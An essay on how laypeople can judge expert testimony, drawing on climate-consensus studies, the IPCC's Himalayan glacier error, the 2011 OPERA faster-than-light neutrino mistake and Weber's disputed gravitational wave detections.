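A novice will find it hard to judge experts by their arguments, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she can't establish whether they are true. She can still see whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one answers them all and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more, though a skilled debater can give the same impression. For example, some critics say that the sun is causing the warming. Climate scientists reply that satellites have measured no upward trend in the sun's output since the late 1970s, and that the stratosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed,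 a pattern expected from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun. A novice can find out whether the critics have a reply, even though she can't check the satellite measurements herself.

Third-party appraisals are easier to find. In 2005 the national science academies of eleven countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, jointly stated that human activities had probably caused most of the recent warming. But an outsider can't dismiss every critic as unqualified. Richard Lindzen, one of the best known, was a professor of meteorology at MIT.

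Goldman illustrates how much interests can matter with a study of research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In the climate debate each side accuses the other of bias, since fossil fuel companies have funded critics and climate scientists depend on grants. It therefore helps to look for people who reached a conclusion against their own interests. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023), examined forecasts that the oil company's own scientists made between 1977 and 2003, and judged 63% to 83% of them accurate. On average, the scientists expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade, which is close to what happened.

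Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. She can use them even if she can't work out the right answers herself, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time may be open to everyone later. Few people can work out in advance that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Climate forecasts are becoming checkable in the same way. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 forecasts published between 1970 and 2007 with what followed. Ten matched the observed warming. The number rose to 14 when the comparison allowed for the fact that the modellers could not have known how much carbon dioxide people would emit. This is good evidence, although the novice can't see a global average temperature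 as she can see an eclipse, and has to take that average from climate scientists too.

### When another expert's agreement adds nothing

Agreement from other experts seems the simplest evidence to use, since the novice only has to count. Goldman's objection is that a guru with a thousand slavish followers is no more credible than a guru with none. He shows this with probabilities. Let H be a claim, X the fact that one expert believes it, and Y the fact that a second expert does. How far X should raise a novice's confidence in H depends on how much more likely the expert is to believe H if it is true than if it is false:

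- Pr(X | H) / Pr(X | not-H)

When both experts believe H, this ratio is multiplied by another:

- Pr(Y | X and H) / Pr(Y | X and not-H)

If the second expert blindly believes whatever the first believes, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and multiplying by it changes nothing. The ratio is also 1 if he follows less blindly and agrees with the first expert 40% of the time whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. The second expert's agreement adds evidence for H only if he is more likely to agree when H is true than when it is false.

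Suppose a novice is 50% confident in a hypothesis H, and an expert has an 80% chance of believing H if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The ratio of those chances is 4, so if the expert believes H, the novice's confidence should rise to 80%. Agreement from a second expert who is just as good and works independently would raise it to 94%, whereas agreement from someone who always follows the first expert would leave it at 80%. Most scientists are somewhere in between. If the second expert has read the first one's work and would agree with it 95% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, their agreement should raise the novice's confidence to about 86%.

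Goldman says a second expert can help either by reaching the claim through a separate route, such as his own experiment, or by looking for flaws in the first expert's reasons. The physicist Richard Muller did some of both. He doubted the published record of surface temperatures and set up Berkeley Earth to compile it again with more weather stations and different statistics. One of his funders was a foundation belonging to Charles Koch, whose company has large interests in oil. In 2011 the project reported almost the same warming over land as earlier groups had. It used many of the same thermometer readings, so it couldn't have caught every error, but it could well have exposed mistakes in how the earlier groups processed the readings.

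The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may treat experts as independent, and so count heads, until she has evidence that one expert's opinion affects another's. Goldman answered that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, and that novices can be expected to know this. David Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, replied that a follower's agreement may still count if he is good at choosing whom to follow. That seems right, but his agreement is then evidence that the person he follows is reliable, and more followers who chose that person for the same reason add little to it. Jennifer Lackey (2013), in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence*, argues that someone who accepted everything uncritically would hardly qualify as an expert. Her point narrows the disagreement, since Goldman also thinks that a novice may presume some independence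 among scientists, who have reasons to criticise one another. He accepted that numbers might settle the matter when nearly all the experts are on one side, but thought such cases were rare.

### Counting the experts who agree

Climate science appears to be one of these rare cases. For *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), Naomi Oreskes read the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003. She classed three-quarters as accepting, openly or by implication, that people are changing the climate. The rest took no position, and none disagreed. For *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), John Cook and colleagues did the same with 11,944 abstracts. Of these, 32.6% endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% took no position. Among the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed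 human-caused warming, which is the source of the familiar 97% figure.

The most common objection is that this percentage leaves out two-thirds of the papers, whose abstracts took no position. When Cook and colleagues asked authors to rate their own papers in full, the share with no position fell to about 36%, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed the consensus. Authors rarely restate what their readers already accept, so the lack of a stated position is weak evidence of doubt.

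David Legates and colleagues objected that the abstracts mostly endorsed a weaker claim than the one people care about. They found only 41 abstracts that explicitly stated that humans had caused most of the warming. The economist Richard Tol criticised the ratings. The raters were volunteers from a website that opposes climate scepticism, and two raters of the same abstract at first disagreed about its position a third of the time. The authors' ratings of their own papers answer much of Tol's criticism, although only a minority of authors replied.

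Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking scientists directly. *Consensus Revisited* (Krista Myers and colleagues, 2021) reports replies from 2,780 earth scientists, 91% of whom said that human activity was the main cause of the warming. Among 153 whose publications confirmed them as climate experts, 98.7% said so. People who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply, but if the survey missed a large group of dissenting specialists, their dissent would also have to be missing from the journals.

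None of these studies measures independence, which matters more than the exact percentage if Goldman is right. Boaz Miller (2013), in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?*, suggests looking for agreement among people of diverse backgrounds and for several lines of evidence that support the same conclusion. Climate science does well on evidence, since thermometers, ocean measurements, ice cores and satellites can go wrong in different ways. It does less well on diversity. Connors and Chavelli (2023), in *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC’s climate science report*, estimate that over 80% of the roughly 39,000 people who wrote the cited papers worked in the global north, and only about 11 of the papers were not in English. Many climate models also share computer code, so agreement between two models can be weaker evidence than it appears.

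Climate scientists agree on the main point but not on everything. The 2021 report gives a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, and a novice has no good reason to prefer one end of it. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that when specialists in a field disagree, laypeople should suspend judgement and not ask other laypeople to settle the question. He also points out that a climate scientist may be right about the warming but wrong about which policy would reduce it, because policy is a different field.

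### A wrong date for the Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC said in its 2007 report on the impacts of climate change that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was very high. Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010), in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, calculated that to disappear by then, the ice would have had to melt 25 times as fast as it did between 1960 and 1999.

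The date probably began as a copying mistake. In 1996 the Russian glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov predicted that the total area of the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. In April 1999 the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* printed his figures with the year 2035. It also said that an unpublished report by another glaciologist, Syed Hasnain, forecast that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, but the report contained no such date. *New Scientist* ran a similar story that year, the conservation group WWF cited *New Scientist* in 2005, and the IPCC cited WWF.

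Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, think the IPCC's authors copied from the magazine *Down to Earth*, not from WWF, which they cited. The wording was nearly identical, and so was a table in which someone had divided a glacier's retreat of 2,840 metres by 21 years instead of 121, giving 135 metres a year instead of 23. WWF had the correct figure. Banerjee and Collins suspect that an author pasted in the magazine's text and lost track of its source, and that a colleague added the WWF reference after a reviewer complained that the section had only one reference.

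By then the date had appeared in two magazines, a WWF report and an IPCC report. In Goldman's terms, the later sources added almost no evidence for the date, because each would have repeated it whether or not it was true.

The review produced warnings. One reviewer noticed that the first sentence had the glaciers vanishing by 2035 while the next had them shrinking by 80%. The Japanese government questioned the probability. The glaciologist Georg Kaser, a lead author of the IPCC's physical science volume, says he warned colleagues about the passage in 2006. The second draft of the section drew 16 comments. The writing team replied to eight of them that it had made revisions, but Banerjee and Collins found that the text had not changed in five of those cases. A reader with no training could have caught one of the errors, because the passage gave the Himalayan glaciers' starting area as 500,000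 square kilometres, when they cover about 33,000.

The claim stood for nearly three years. In November 2009 the journal *Science* covered an Indian government paper that disputed it, and Cogley and others traced the claim's sources. On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) acknowledged that the estimates were "poorly substantiated" and that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. The IPCC kept its broader conclusion that mountain glaciers would lose ice faster this century. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, had already pointed out that the date was not in the Summary for Policymakers or the overall synthesis. But the IPCC was slow to respond. According to Skeptical Science, the website whose volunteers rated the abstracts for Cook, an outside review found that the IPCC had taken more than a month.

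The United Nations and the IPCC had requested that review from the InterAcademy Council, which the world's science academies had set up. According to The Hindu, the review found weaknesses in how the IPCC reviewed drafts and corrected errors, and in how the Indian government had handled the drafts it received for comment. *Climate change assessments* (InterAcademy Council, 2010) recommended, among other changes, more authority for review editors, a policy on conflicts of interest and an executive committee to act between the IPCC's full meetings. An IPCC task group redrafted the procedures (IPCC, 2011), under which newspapers and magazines are now generally not valid sources.

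Since 2011 the IPCC has also had a protocol for errors, which anyone can report. If the original authors deny an error, people who did not write the chapter examine the claim, and if they can't reach agreement with the authors, an independent committee of at least three experts takes over. This may be the most useful of the reforms, because authors already had a duty in 2007 to check the quality of every source, and a rule against citing magazines would not have excluded a passage that cited WWF.

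The IPCC is working on its seventh assessment and chose 664 experts for the main volumes in August 2025. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, the first expert reviews in this cycle were due to start in October 2025 and the second in May 2026, with reviews continuing into 2027. At the end of 2025 governments had not agreed when the main volumes should appear, though many wanted them in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. As of late 2026, the 2021 report is still the IPCC's latest full account of the physical science.

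### Can laypeople do the judging?

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman. She argues that anyone with a secondary education and access to the web can judge whom to believe about the climate. In her view, the layperson should first rank people by expertise, from those with no scientific training, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers in the field and its recognised leaders. The next step is to look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, faked results or quotations taken out of context. The layperson should also check whether people inquire responsibly. It counts against them if they avoid peer review or keep repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. Finally, the layperson should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree.

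Anderson's criteria work well on the Oregon Petition, which rejects the case for limiting greenhouse gases and has over 31,000 American signatures. A first degree in science was enough to sign, so most of the signatories rank low on her scale. But people can also fake the signs of expertise. In 1998 the petition's organisers sent it out with an article formatted like a paper from the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, and the Academy had to announce that it was not involved. Anderson's method depends on the layperson finding such facts, and several experiments have tested how well people do when they look things up.

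Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity*, asked about 3,000 Americans to rate popular news articles within two days of publication, and took professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the correct answers. People randomly assigned to search online first were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a rise of about six percentage points. In another experiment, people rated each article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly doubted a false article, about 18% believed it after searching, while only about 6% of those who had believed it came to doubt it. The effect was about as large for articles several months old, even though fact-checks had appeared by then.

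The researchers then recorded people's search results. The harm was concentrated among those whose search engines returned unreliable sites. When people pasted in the headline or address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. The articles were news stories, many about politics, and a search about the greenhouse effect would usually turn up much better material. But someone who searches for the exact words of a sceptical article may well find more articles like it.

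Giving people the evidence doesn't always help either. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, showed 1,111 Americans a small table of results from an invented study. When the table was about a skin cream, more than half misread it, and people who were good with numbers did better. When the same figures were about gun control, people who were good with numbers did much better if the right answer suited their politics than if it didn't. A 2021 replication by Emil Persson and colleagues also found political bias, but didn't find that it was stronger in people who were good with numbers.

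Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. In one task, participants compared the websites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had broken away over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Most of the students chose the College, and many of the historians could not decide. The students and historians had mostly stayed on the two sites, reading the articles and judging the design, while the fact-checkers soon left to see what others had written about the two organisations.

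## The faster-than-light neutrino result of 2011: tracing an error to an auxiliary instrument

Goldman's tests help people choose between experts, but they are little help when the experts are honest and competent and their equipment is faulty. In September 2011, physicists at OPERA, an experiment beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in central Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN had reached them slightly sooner than light would have. Neutrinos have very little mass and pass through rock almost undisturbed. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, they cannot travel faster than light, so a correct result would have upset much of modern physics. The result was wrong, mainly because a fibre-optic connector was not fully screwed in.

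### How OPERA timed the neutrinos

The team had built the OPERA detector to detect neutrinos changing from one type into another, and measuring their speed was a sideline. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes the method. At CERN, an accelerator fired protons at a graphite target in pulses lasting 10,500 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The collisions made short-lived particles, which decayed into neutrinos as they flew down a kilometre-long tunnel. The neutrinos then travelled through about 730 km of rock to Gran Sasso, where a few hit OPERA or the rock in front of it. Charged particles from these hits made plastic strips in the detector flash, and the electronics recorded the time of the first flash.

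Nobody could tell which proton had led to which neutrino, so the team could not time the neutrinos one by one. A monitor at CERN recorded how the number of protons rose and fell during each pulse. The physicists added up these profiles for all the pulses that had produced a detected neutrino, then shifted the arrival times of 16,111 neutrinos until the times fitted the combined profile as closely as possible. The best shift gave the flight time.

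The clocks at the two laboratories had to agree to within a few nanoseconds, but the existing GPS receivers were only accurate to about 100. In 2008 the team installed an atomic clock and a better receiver at each end. Both receivers used the same satellites at the same moment, so most errors in the satellite signals cancelled out. *Time shift in the OPERA setup with muons*, in Europhysics News, points out that this work is delicate and that OPERA needed outside specialists for it. METAS, the Swiss national measurement institute, calibrated the equipment. Its German counterpart, PTB, then took a portable device to both sites and found a remaining difference of 2.3 nanoseconds, which the team corrected for.

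Specialists in geodesy, the measurement of positions on the Earth, worked out the distance. GPS doesn't work underground, so they fixed reference points at both ends of the 10 km road tunnel through the mountain and surveyed from there to the detector. They measured the path from the proton monitor to OPERA as 731,278.0 metres, give or take 20 centimetres. Monitoring of the laboratory's position was precise enough to show that the L'Aquila earthquake of April 2009 had moved it by 7 centimetres. Presumably few of OPERA's particle physicists could have checked any of this, so their dependence on the surveyors and the measurement institutes was largely opaque.

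The last link was an optical fibre 8.3 km long, which carried the time from the GPS equipment on the surface down to OPERA's master clock. The signal took about 41,000 nanoseconds to get there, and the physicists had to allow for the delay. In 2006 they measured it using a spare fibre. They sent a signal down both fibres to get the difference between the two delays, then down one and back up the other to get the sum, and from these they calculated each delay. In 2007 they carried an atomic clock underground and got the same answer.

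Light would have covered the distance in 2,439,281 nanoseconds. The neutrinos seemed to take 60.7 nanoseconds less, a lead of about 18 metres. The team gave a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds, from the limited number of neutrinos, and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4, from the equipment and methods. The lead was six times the combined uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds, or "six sigma". Particle physicists usually require five before they announce a discovery. Even so, Adam and colleagues offered no theory to explain the result and said they would keep looking for unknown errors.

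### What the experiment tested

Early in the twentieth century the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment in physics never tests a theory by itself, only together with its auxiliary assumptions. OPERA's measurement tested a claim of relativity, T, together with at least five of them:

- T: neutrinos do not travel faster than light
- A₁: the path is 731,278 metres long
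- A₂: the clocks at CERN and Gran Sasso agree
- A₃: the time signal reaches the master clock after the delay measured in 2006 and 2007
- A₄: the master clock runs at the right rate
- A₅: the proton profiles are accurate

Let O be the prediction that the neutrinos will not seem to beat light by more than the stated uncertainty. The logic is then:

- If T and A₁ and A₂ and A₃ and A₄ and A₅, then O.
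- Not O.
- Therefore at least one of T, A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ and A₅ is false.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't show which assumption to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples of this problem from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist. The error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's general relativity later replaced. Physicists who wanted to protect relativity by blaming OPERA's equipment were therefore using a strategy that had once failed to save Newton's theory.

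Duhem thought the problem arose only in physics, and he left the choice to scientists' "good sense". The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge in the middle of the twentieth century. He compared a person's beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the web, some belief has to change, but a person can keep any particular belief "come what may" by changing enough of the others. After OPERA's announcement, for example, some theorists suggested that neutrinos might take short cuts through extra dimensions, which would have preserved both the measurement and the rule that nothing travels faster than light. Quine later accepted that a test need not involve the whole of science, only a large enough part of it, which he called a "critical semantic mass", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination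 of Scientific Theory*.

Quine thought some options were more sensible than others. He said people prefer to change as few beliefs as they can, and to change the ones that matter least to the rest of what they believe. Much of physics depends on relativity, and almost none of it depends on the belief that a particular connector was working properly, so on this principle we should give up the belief about the connector first. But Quine presented the preference as a fact of human psychology, justified by its usefulness. It would be better to have a reason to think the less disruptive explanation is more likely to be true.

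### Dividing the blame with probabilities

There was already a lot of evidence against faster-than-light neutrinos. In 1987 detectors on Earth picked up neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away, within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. Those neutrinos had far less energy than CERN's, so neutrinos might still have exceeded the speed of light only at high energies. But Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow argued that high-energy neutrinos moving faster than light would lose energy by producing pairs of electrons and their antiparticles. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso on the same beam, looked for these pairs and found none, which limited any excess speed to about a thousandth of what OPERA had reported. The physicist Matt Strassler (2012) wrote in *OPERA* that he couldn't recall talking to a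 single serious scientist who thought the result was likely to be correct.

Bayes' rule shows how such background evidence bears on a new reading. Let V be a real violation of the speed limit, F a fault that nobody has noticed, and R the reading of 60 nanoseconds. Then:

- Pr(F | R) / Pr(V | R) = [Pr(F) / Pr(V)] × [Pr(R | F) / Pr(R | V)]

Suppose that before the experiment a physicist gives faster-than-light neutrinos one chance in a million and an unnoticed fault one chance in a hundred. If each would be equally likely to produce this reading, the reading leaves their relative odds unchanged at 0.01 / 0.000001, or 10,000 to 1 in favour of a fault.

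These figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Someone who thought a violation a thousand times more likely, at one in a thousand, should still favour a fault by 10 to 1. Further evidence could still strengthen the case against relativity. If independent checks of every part of the equipment cut the chance of an unnoticed fault to one in 100,000, the original odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of a fault would fall to 10 to 1. A matching result from a second laboratory with entirely separate equipment could have much the same effect. If each laboratory had one chance in a hundred of a fault, and two faults had one chance in ten of giving the same reading, the chance of being misled by both would also be one in 100,000.

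The philosopher Jon Dorling proposed this kind of answer to Duhem in 1979. One of his examples was a nineteenth-century discrepancy in the Moon's motion, which could be blamed either on Newton's theory or on the assumption that tides were too weak to matter. Dorling started with 90% confidence in the theory and 60% in the assumption, and calculated that the discrepancy should lower his confidence in the theory to just under 90% and in the assumption to 0.3%. Deborah Mayo objected that such results depend on what people happened to believe beforehand, and that scientists settle the matter by testing the assumptions separately. Her point applies to OPERA, because the odds of 10,000 to 1 were a good reason to suspect the equipment but no reason to suspect any particular part of it.

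At six sigma, random errors alone would produce so large a lead only about once in a billion experiments, but only if the stated uncertainties are right. Adam and colleagues listed twelve sources of systematic error and combined them by adding their squares and taking the square root. The largest entry was 5 nanoseconds, for the proton monitor. The fibre's entry was 1 nanosecond, based on how precisely they had measured its delay in 2006 and 2007. The list did not cover the chance that the delay had changed since. If the fibre's entry had been 73 nanoseconds, the amount by which it turned out to be wrong, the lead would have been only about 0.8 sigma. More data would have made the mistaken result look more significant, because the statistical uncertainty would have shrunk while the fault stayed the same size.

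### Finding the two faults

OPERA presented the result at CERN on 23 September 2011 and asked other physicists to look for mistakes. According to Strassler, the team spent the next two months mostly on its analysis and relativity calculations. One reason may be that outsiders sent in many questions and could only ask about things described in the paper. *phantom of opera* (2011), a post on the physics blog Résonaances, suspected that the team had measured the proton profiles badly, but praised the team's work on the distance and the clocks.

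CERN then tested that suspicion by sending pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, so that the team could match each neutrino to a pulse without relying on the proton profiles. About 20 neutrinos arrived, again too early. In a November update, CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* said that the test confirmed the accuracy of the timing. The test ruled out one source of error, but the new run used the same fibre and master clock as the first. If the profiles had accounted for a quarter of the one-in-a-hundred chance of a fault, ruling them out would have lowered the odds in favour of a fault only from 10,000 to 1 to about 7,500 to 1.

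The team remeasured the fibre's delay on 6–8 December, for the first time since 2007, and found that it had grown by about 75 nanoseconds. Strassler explains how a badly fitted connector could cause this. Each time signal was a pulse of laser light, which a converter box turned into a rising voltage, and the master clock registered the signal when the voltage reached 5 volts. With the connector not fully screwed in, less light got into the box, so the voltage rose more slowly and the clock registered the signal late. OPERA's clock then ran behind, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive early. When the team tightened the connector, the delay returned to its old value.

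*Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2012), by OPERA member Giorgio Giacomelli, describes a meeting at which the team corrected for the fibre and found that the neutrinos now appeared slower than light, as though they were heavy particles. They checked the calculation and got the same answer. A young colleague said, "let us hope that there is not a second error". A few days later the Strasbourg group found that the recorded time of a test signal depended on when in the data-taking cycle they sent it. The master clock was running fast by 0.124 parts per million, so it gained 74 nanoseconds in each 0.6-second cycle before the time signal reset it. This made the neutrinos seem late, which hid part of the fibre's effect.

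The team still didn't know how long the connector had been loose. A photograph taken for another purpose in October 2011 showed it already badly fitted, but they could find no earlier picture. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) describes how they found the answer using LVD, a detector about 160 metres away in the same laboratory. Cosmic rays produce charged particles called muons in the atmosphere. The mountain is thinner on one side, and every few days a muon came in almost horizontally from that side and passed through OPERA and then LVD. To study large cosmic-ray showers, the two groups had originally looked for particles that reached both detectors at once. Now they used 306 of the near-horizontal muons to compare the detectors' clocks.

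The recorded times differed by an average of 595 ± 8 nanoseconds before August 2008 and after the repair, and by 668 ± 4 nanoseconds in between. The shift of 73 ± 9 nanoseconds matched the fibre's extra delay and lasted through all the neutrino runs. Comparing two clocks can't by itself show which one shifted, which is a small instance of Duhem's problem. Agafonova and colleagues attributed the shift to OPERA because LVD's three clocks had stayed in step with one another, and because the shift ended when OPERA's team fixed the connector. Only nine of the muons came after the repair, so the evidence that the shift ended then is weaker than the rest. The comparison used neither the CERN beam nor the 730 km distance, so a mistake in either could not have caused the shift.

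After correcting both faults, OPERA's team reported that the neutrinos' speed differed from that of light by 2.7 ± 3.1 ± 3.4 parts per million, which is consistent with no difference. In May 2012 CERN sent short pulses for another two weeks. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) describes this run, which used better electronics and a new system to monitor the fibre's delay and the clock's rate. The neutrinos arrived 0.6 ± 0.4 ± 3.0 nanoseconds early, which is also consistent with the speed of light.

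Other detectors also measured a neutrino speed consistent with that of light. In March 2012, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported that seven neutrinos from the earlier short pulses had arrived 0.3 ± 4.9 ± 9.0 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. ICARUS's timing was only partly independent of OPERA's, though CERN described it as independent. ICARUS used the same proton monitor and the same GPS link between the laboratories, but it had its own detector and its own path for the time signal, whose delay the team had measured in December 2011, so it didn't share OPERA's faults. With 25 neutrinos from the May run, *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) gives 0.10 ± 0.67 ± 2.39 nanoseconds. The other two experiments at Gran Sasso that timed the neutrinos, Borexino and LVD,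 agreed.

The surveyors and measurement institutes had done their work well, though it was the work the physicists were least able to check. The main fault was in a connector that anyone in the laboratory could have looked at. The team had measured the fibre's delay by two methods, but both times before the connector moved in 2008, so neither measurement could have caught the change. Strassler calls it "more than a little mystifying" that nobody repeated the calibration every year. In *How LVD Helped Solve OPERA's Mystery* (2012) he also asks why nobody compared muons with LVD before the announcement. OPERA's leaders resigned on 30 March 2012.

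He thinks the team was also unlucky. Both sets of neutrinos tended to arrive early in the clock's 0.6-second cycle, when the clock had gained little time. If the first run's neutrinos had been spread evenly over the cycle, that run would have shown perhaps half the lead of the second, and the disagreement between the two runs would have exposed a fault by November.

### Looking harder at unwelcome results

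Giacomelli says the result embarrassed physicists, who immediately suggested remeasuring the cables and checking the analysis. If the clock's error had completely cancelled the fibre's, the neutrinos would have appeared to travel at the speed of light, and probably nobody would have looked at the connector. Critics of science often complain that researchers search hard for errors in results they don't like and accept the others too easily, so the remaining errors favour what everyone already believes. Richard Feynman gave an example in a 1974 speech. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and later values rose gradually instead of jumping to the right one. Feynman attributed this to physicists looking for reasons to reject numbers well above Millikan's.

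Part of this habit is reasonable. Suppose an experiment has one chance in a hundred of a fault, and nine faults in ten would push the reading noticeably away from the expected value. If the reading comes out as expected, the chance of a fault falls to about one in a thousand. If it comes out 60 nanoseconds off, a fault becomes very likely, so a team with limited time should search harder for one. But any fault that remains behind an expected reading is one that makes a wrong reading look right, so agreement with theory is weaker evidence when nobody has checked the equipment as carefully as they would have after a surprise.

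One safeguard is blind analysis. Weber's team at CMS used it by not looking at the decisive data until reviewers had approved the method. Researchers can also add an unknown number to their result and remove it only after settling their methods. In the 1930s the physicist Frank Dunnington had a machinist build an important angle into his apparatus and keep its exact size secret, so that Dunnington couldn't calculate his result until he had finished measuring. At OPERA, Adam and colleagues similarly analysed the data with old values from 2006 for the distance and several delays, and left other delays out. The neutrinos came out 1,048.5 nanoseconds early, which was obviously wrong and gave no clue to the real answer. Only after finishing their calibrations did they put in the proper values, which took off 987.8 nanoseconds and left 60.7.

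The blind analysis is good evidence that nobody steered the result towards a sensational value or a safe one. But blinding couldn't reveal the loose connector, because the final calibration still relied on the fibre delay from 2006 and 2007. It also can't prevent bias once the researchers have seen the answer. After correcting one fault, OPERA's team got a speed that was too low. They kept looking, corrected a second fault and got the speed of light. A sceptic could fairly suspect that they stopped there because it was the result they expected.

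The muons are the best evidence against that suspicion. They revealed the size of the fibre's effect without relying on the speed of neutrinos. They also showed the master clock gaining 114 ± 14 nanoseconds per second, which agreed reasonably well with the team's direct measurement of 124. The May 2012 run then tested the corrected account on new neutrinos, with the fibre and the clock monitored.

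Strassler advises future experimenters to list every part that could affect the measurement and check each one in more than one way before announcing anything. If a team completes these checks before it sees the result, a welcome answer gets the same scrutiny as an unwelcome one. Some experiments also feed artificial signals through the whole apparatus, which can expose a faulty part that nobody thought to list.

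## Gravitational wave detectors: how to tell that a new instrument works

An artificial signal is a fair test of an instrument only if it resembles the real signal. The physicists who built the first gravitational wave detectors couldn't compare the two, because nobody had yet detected a gravitational wave. According to Einstein's general theory of relativity, accelerating masses, such as two stars orbiting each other, produce these waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze space as they travel at the speed of light. The physicists had no wave of known strength to test their detectors on, whereas a laboratory can test a blood analyser on a sample with a known amount of cholesterol.

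### Weber's metal bars

Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, began searching for gravitational waves in 1960. His detectors were aluminium cylinders that would ring when a wave of the right frequency passed through. *Passion for Gravitational Waves* (2018) describes one that weighed 1.2 tonnes, was about 1.5 metres long and rang at 1,657 hertz. Crystals on its surface turned the vibrations into a voltage. According to *Gravitation radiation observations* (2017), they could register a change in length of about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a tenth of the width of a proton.

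Heat and traffic also make a metal bar vibrate, so a jump in one bar was weak evidence of a gravitational wave. Weber therefore ran bars far apart and looked for coincidences, moments when two bars jumped together. In 1969 he announced that bars in Maryland and near Chicago had jumped together more often than chance could explain. He later estimated the number of chance coincidences by shifting one bar's record in time and counting again, since a real wave could not produce matches between recordings from different times.

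Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves about 1,000 times as often as general relativity predicted, according to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. Other physicists still took him seriously enough to build their own detectors, but six experiments found nothing. Richard Garwin of IBM saw a single pulse in six months, and it was probably noise.

Critics also found mistakes in how Weber handled his data. He admitted that an error in a computer program had created false coincidences. Some critics suspected him of adjusting the threshold for counting a jump until he got the most impressive result. He also reported coincidences between one of his bars and another group's, but because of a mix-up over time zones, he had compared recordings made four hours apart. No gravitational wave could have caused those coincidences, so his method could evidently produce an excess of coincidences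 without a real signal.

Weber's critics calibrated their bars by giving them small pushes of known energy. Their method of analysis detected these pulses, but Weber's did not. Weber accepted that their method was better for short pulses, but argued that real waves might come in longer ones. The critics then tried his method on their own data and looked for long pulses, and still found nothing. Weber had also suggested that a bar might store energy that even a weak wave could release, producing a large jump. Ronald Drever and colleagues tested this by feeding pulses too weak to detect into their bar for two months, and none became detectable.

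By 1975 most physicists agreed that Weber was wrong, though he defended his results until his death in 2000. In 1976 he directly answered one of the accusations by publishing evidence that the excess of coincidences persisted over a wide range of thresholds, but according to Nautilus nobody thought it worth a reply.

### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins followed the dispute in the 1970s. In his book *Changing Order* (1985), he argued that it had trapped the physicists in a circle, which he called the experimenters' regress:

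- To find out whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, we need a detector that works.
- To find out whether a detector works, we have to see whether it gives the right result.
- To know what the right result is, we have to know whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth.

With most instruments, it is clear whether they work. Collins had also studied a physicist who struggled to build copies of a new kind of laser, but everyone could tell when one worked because it could vaporise concrete.

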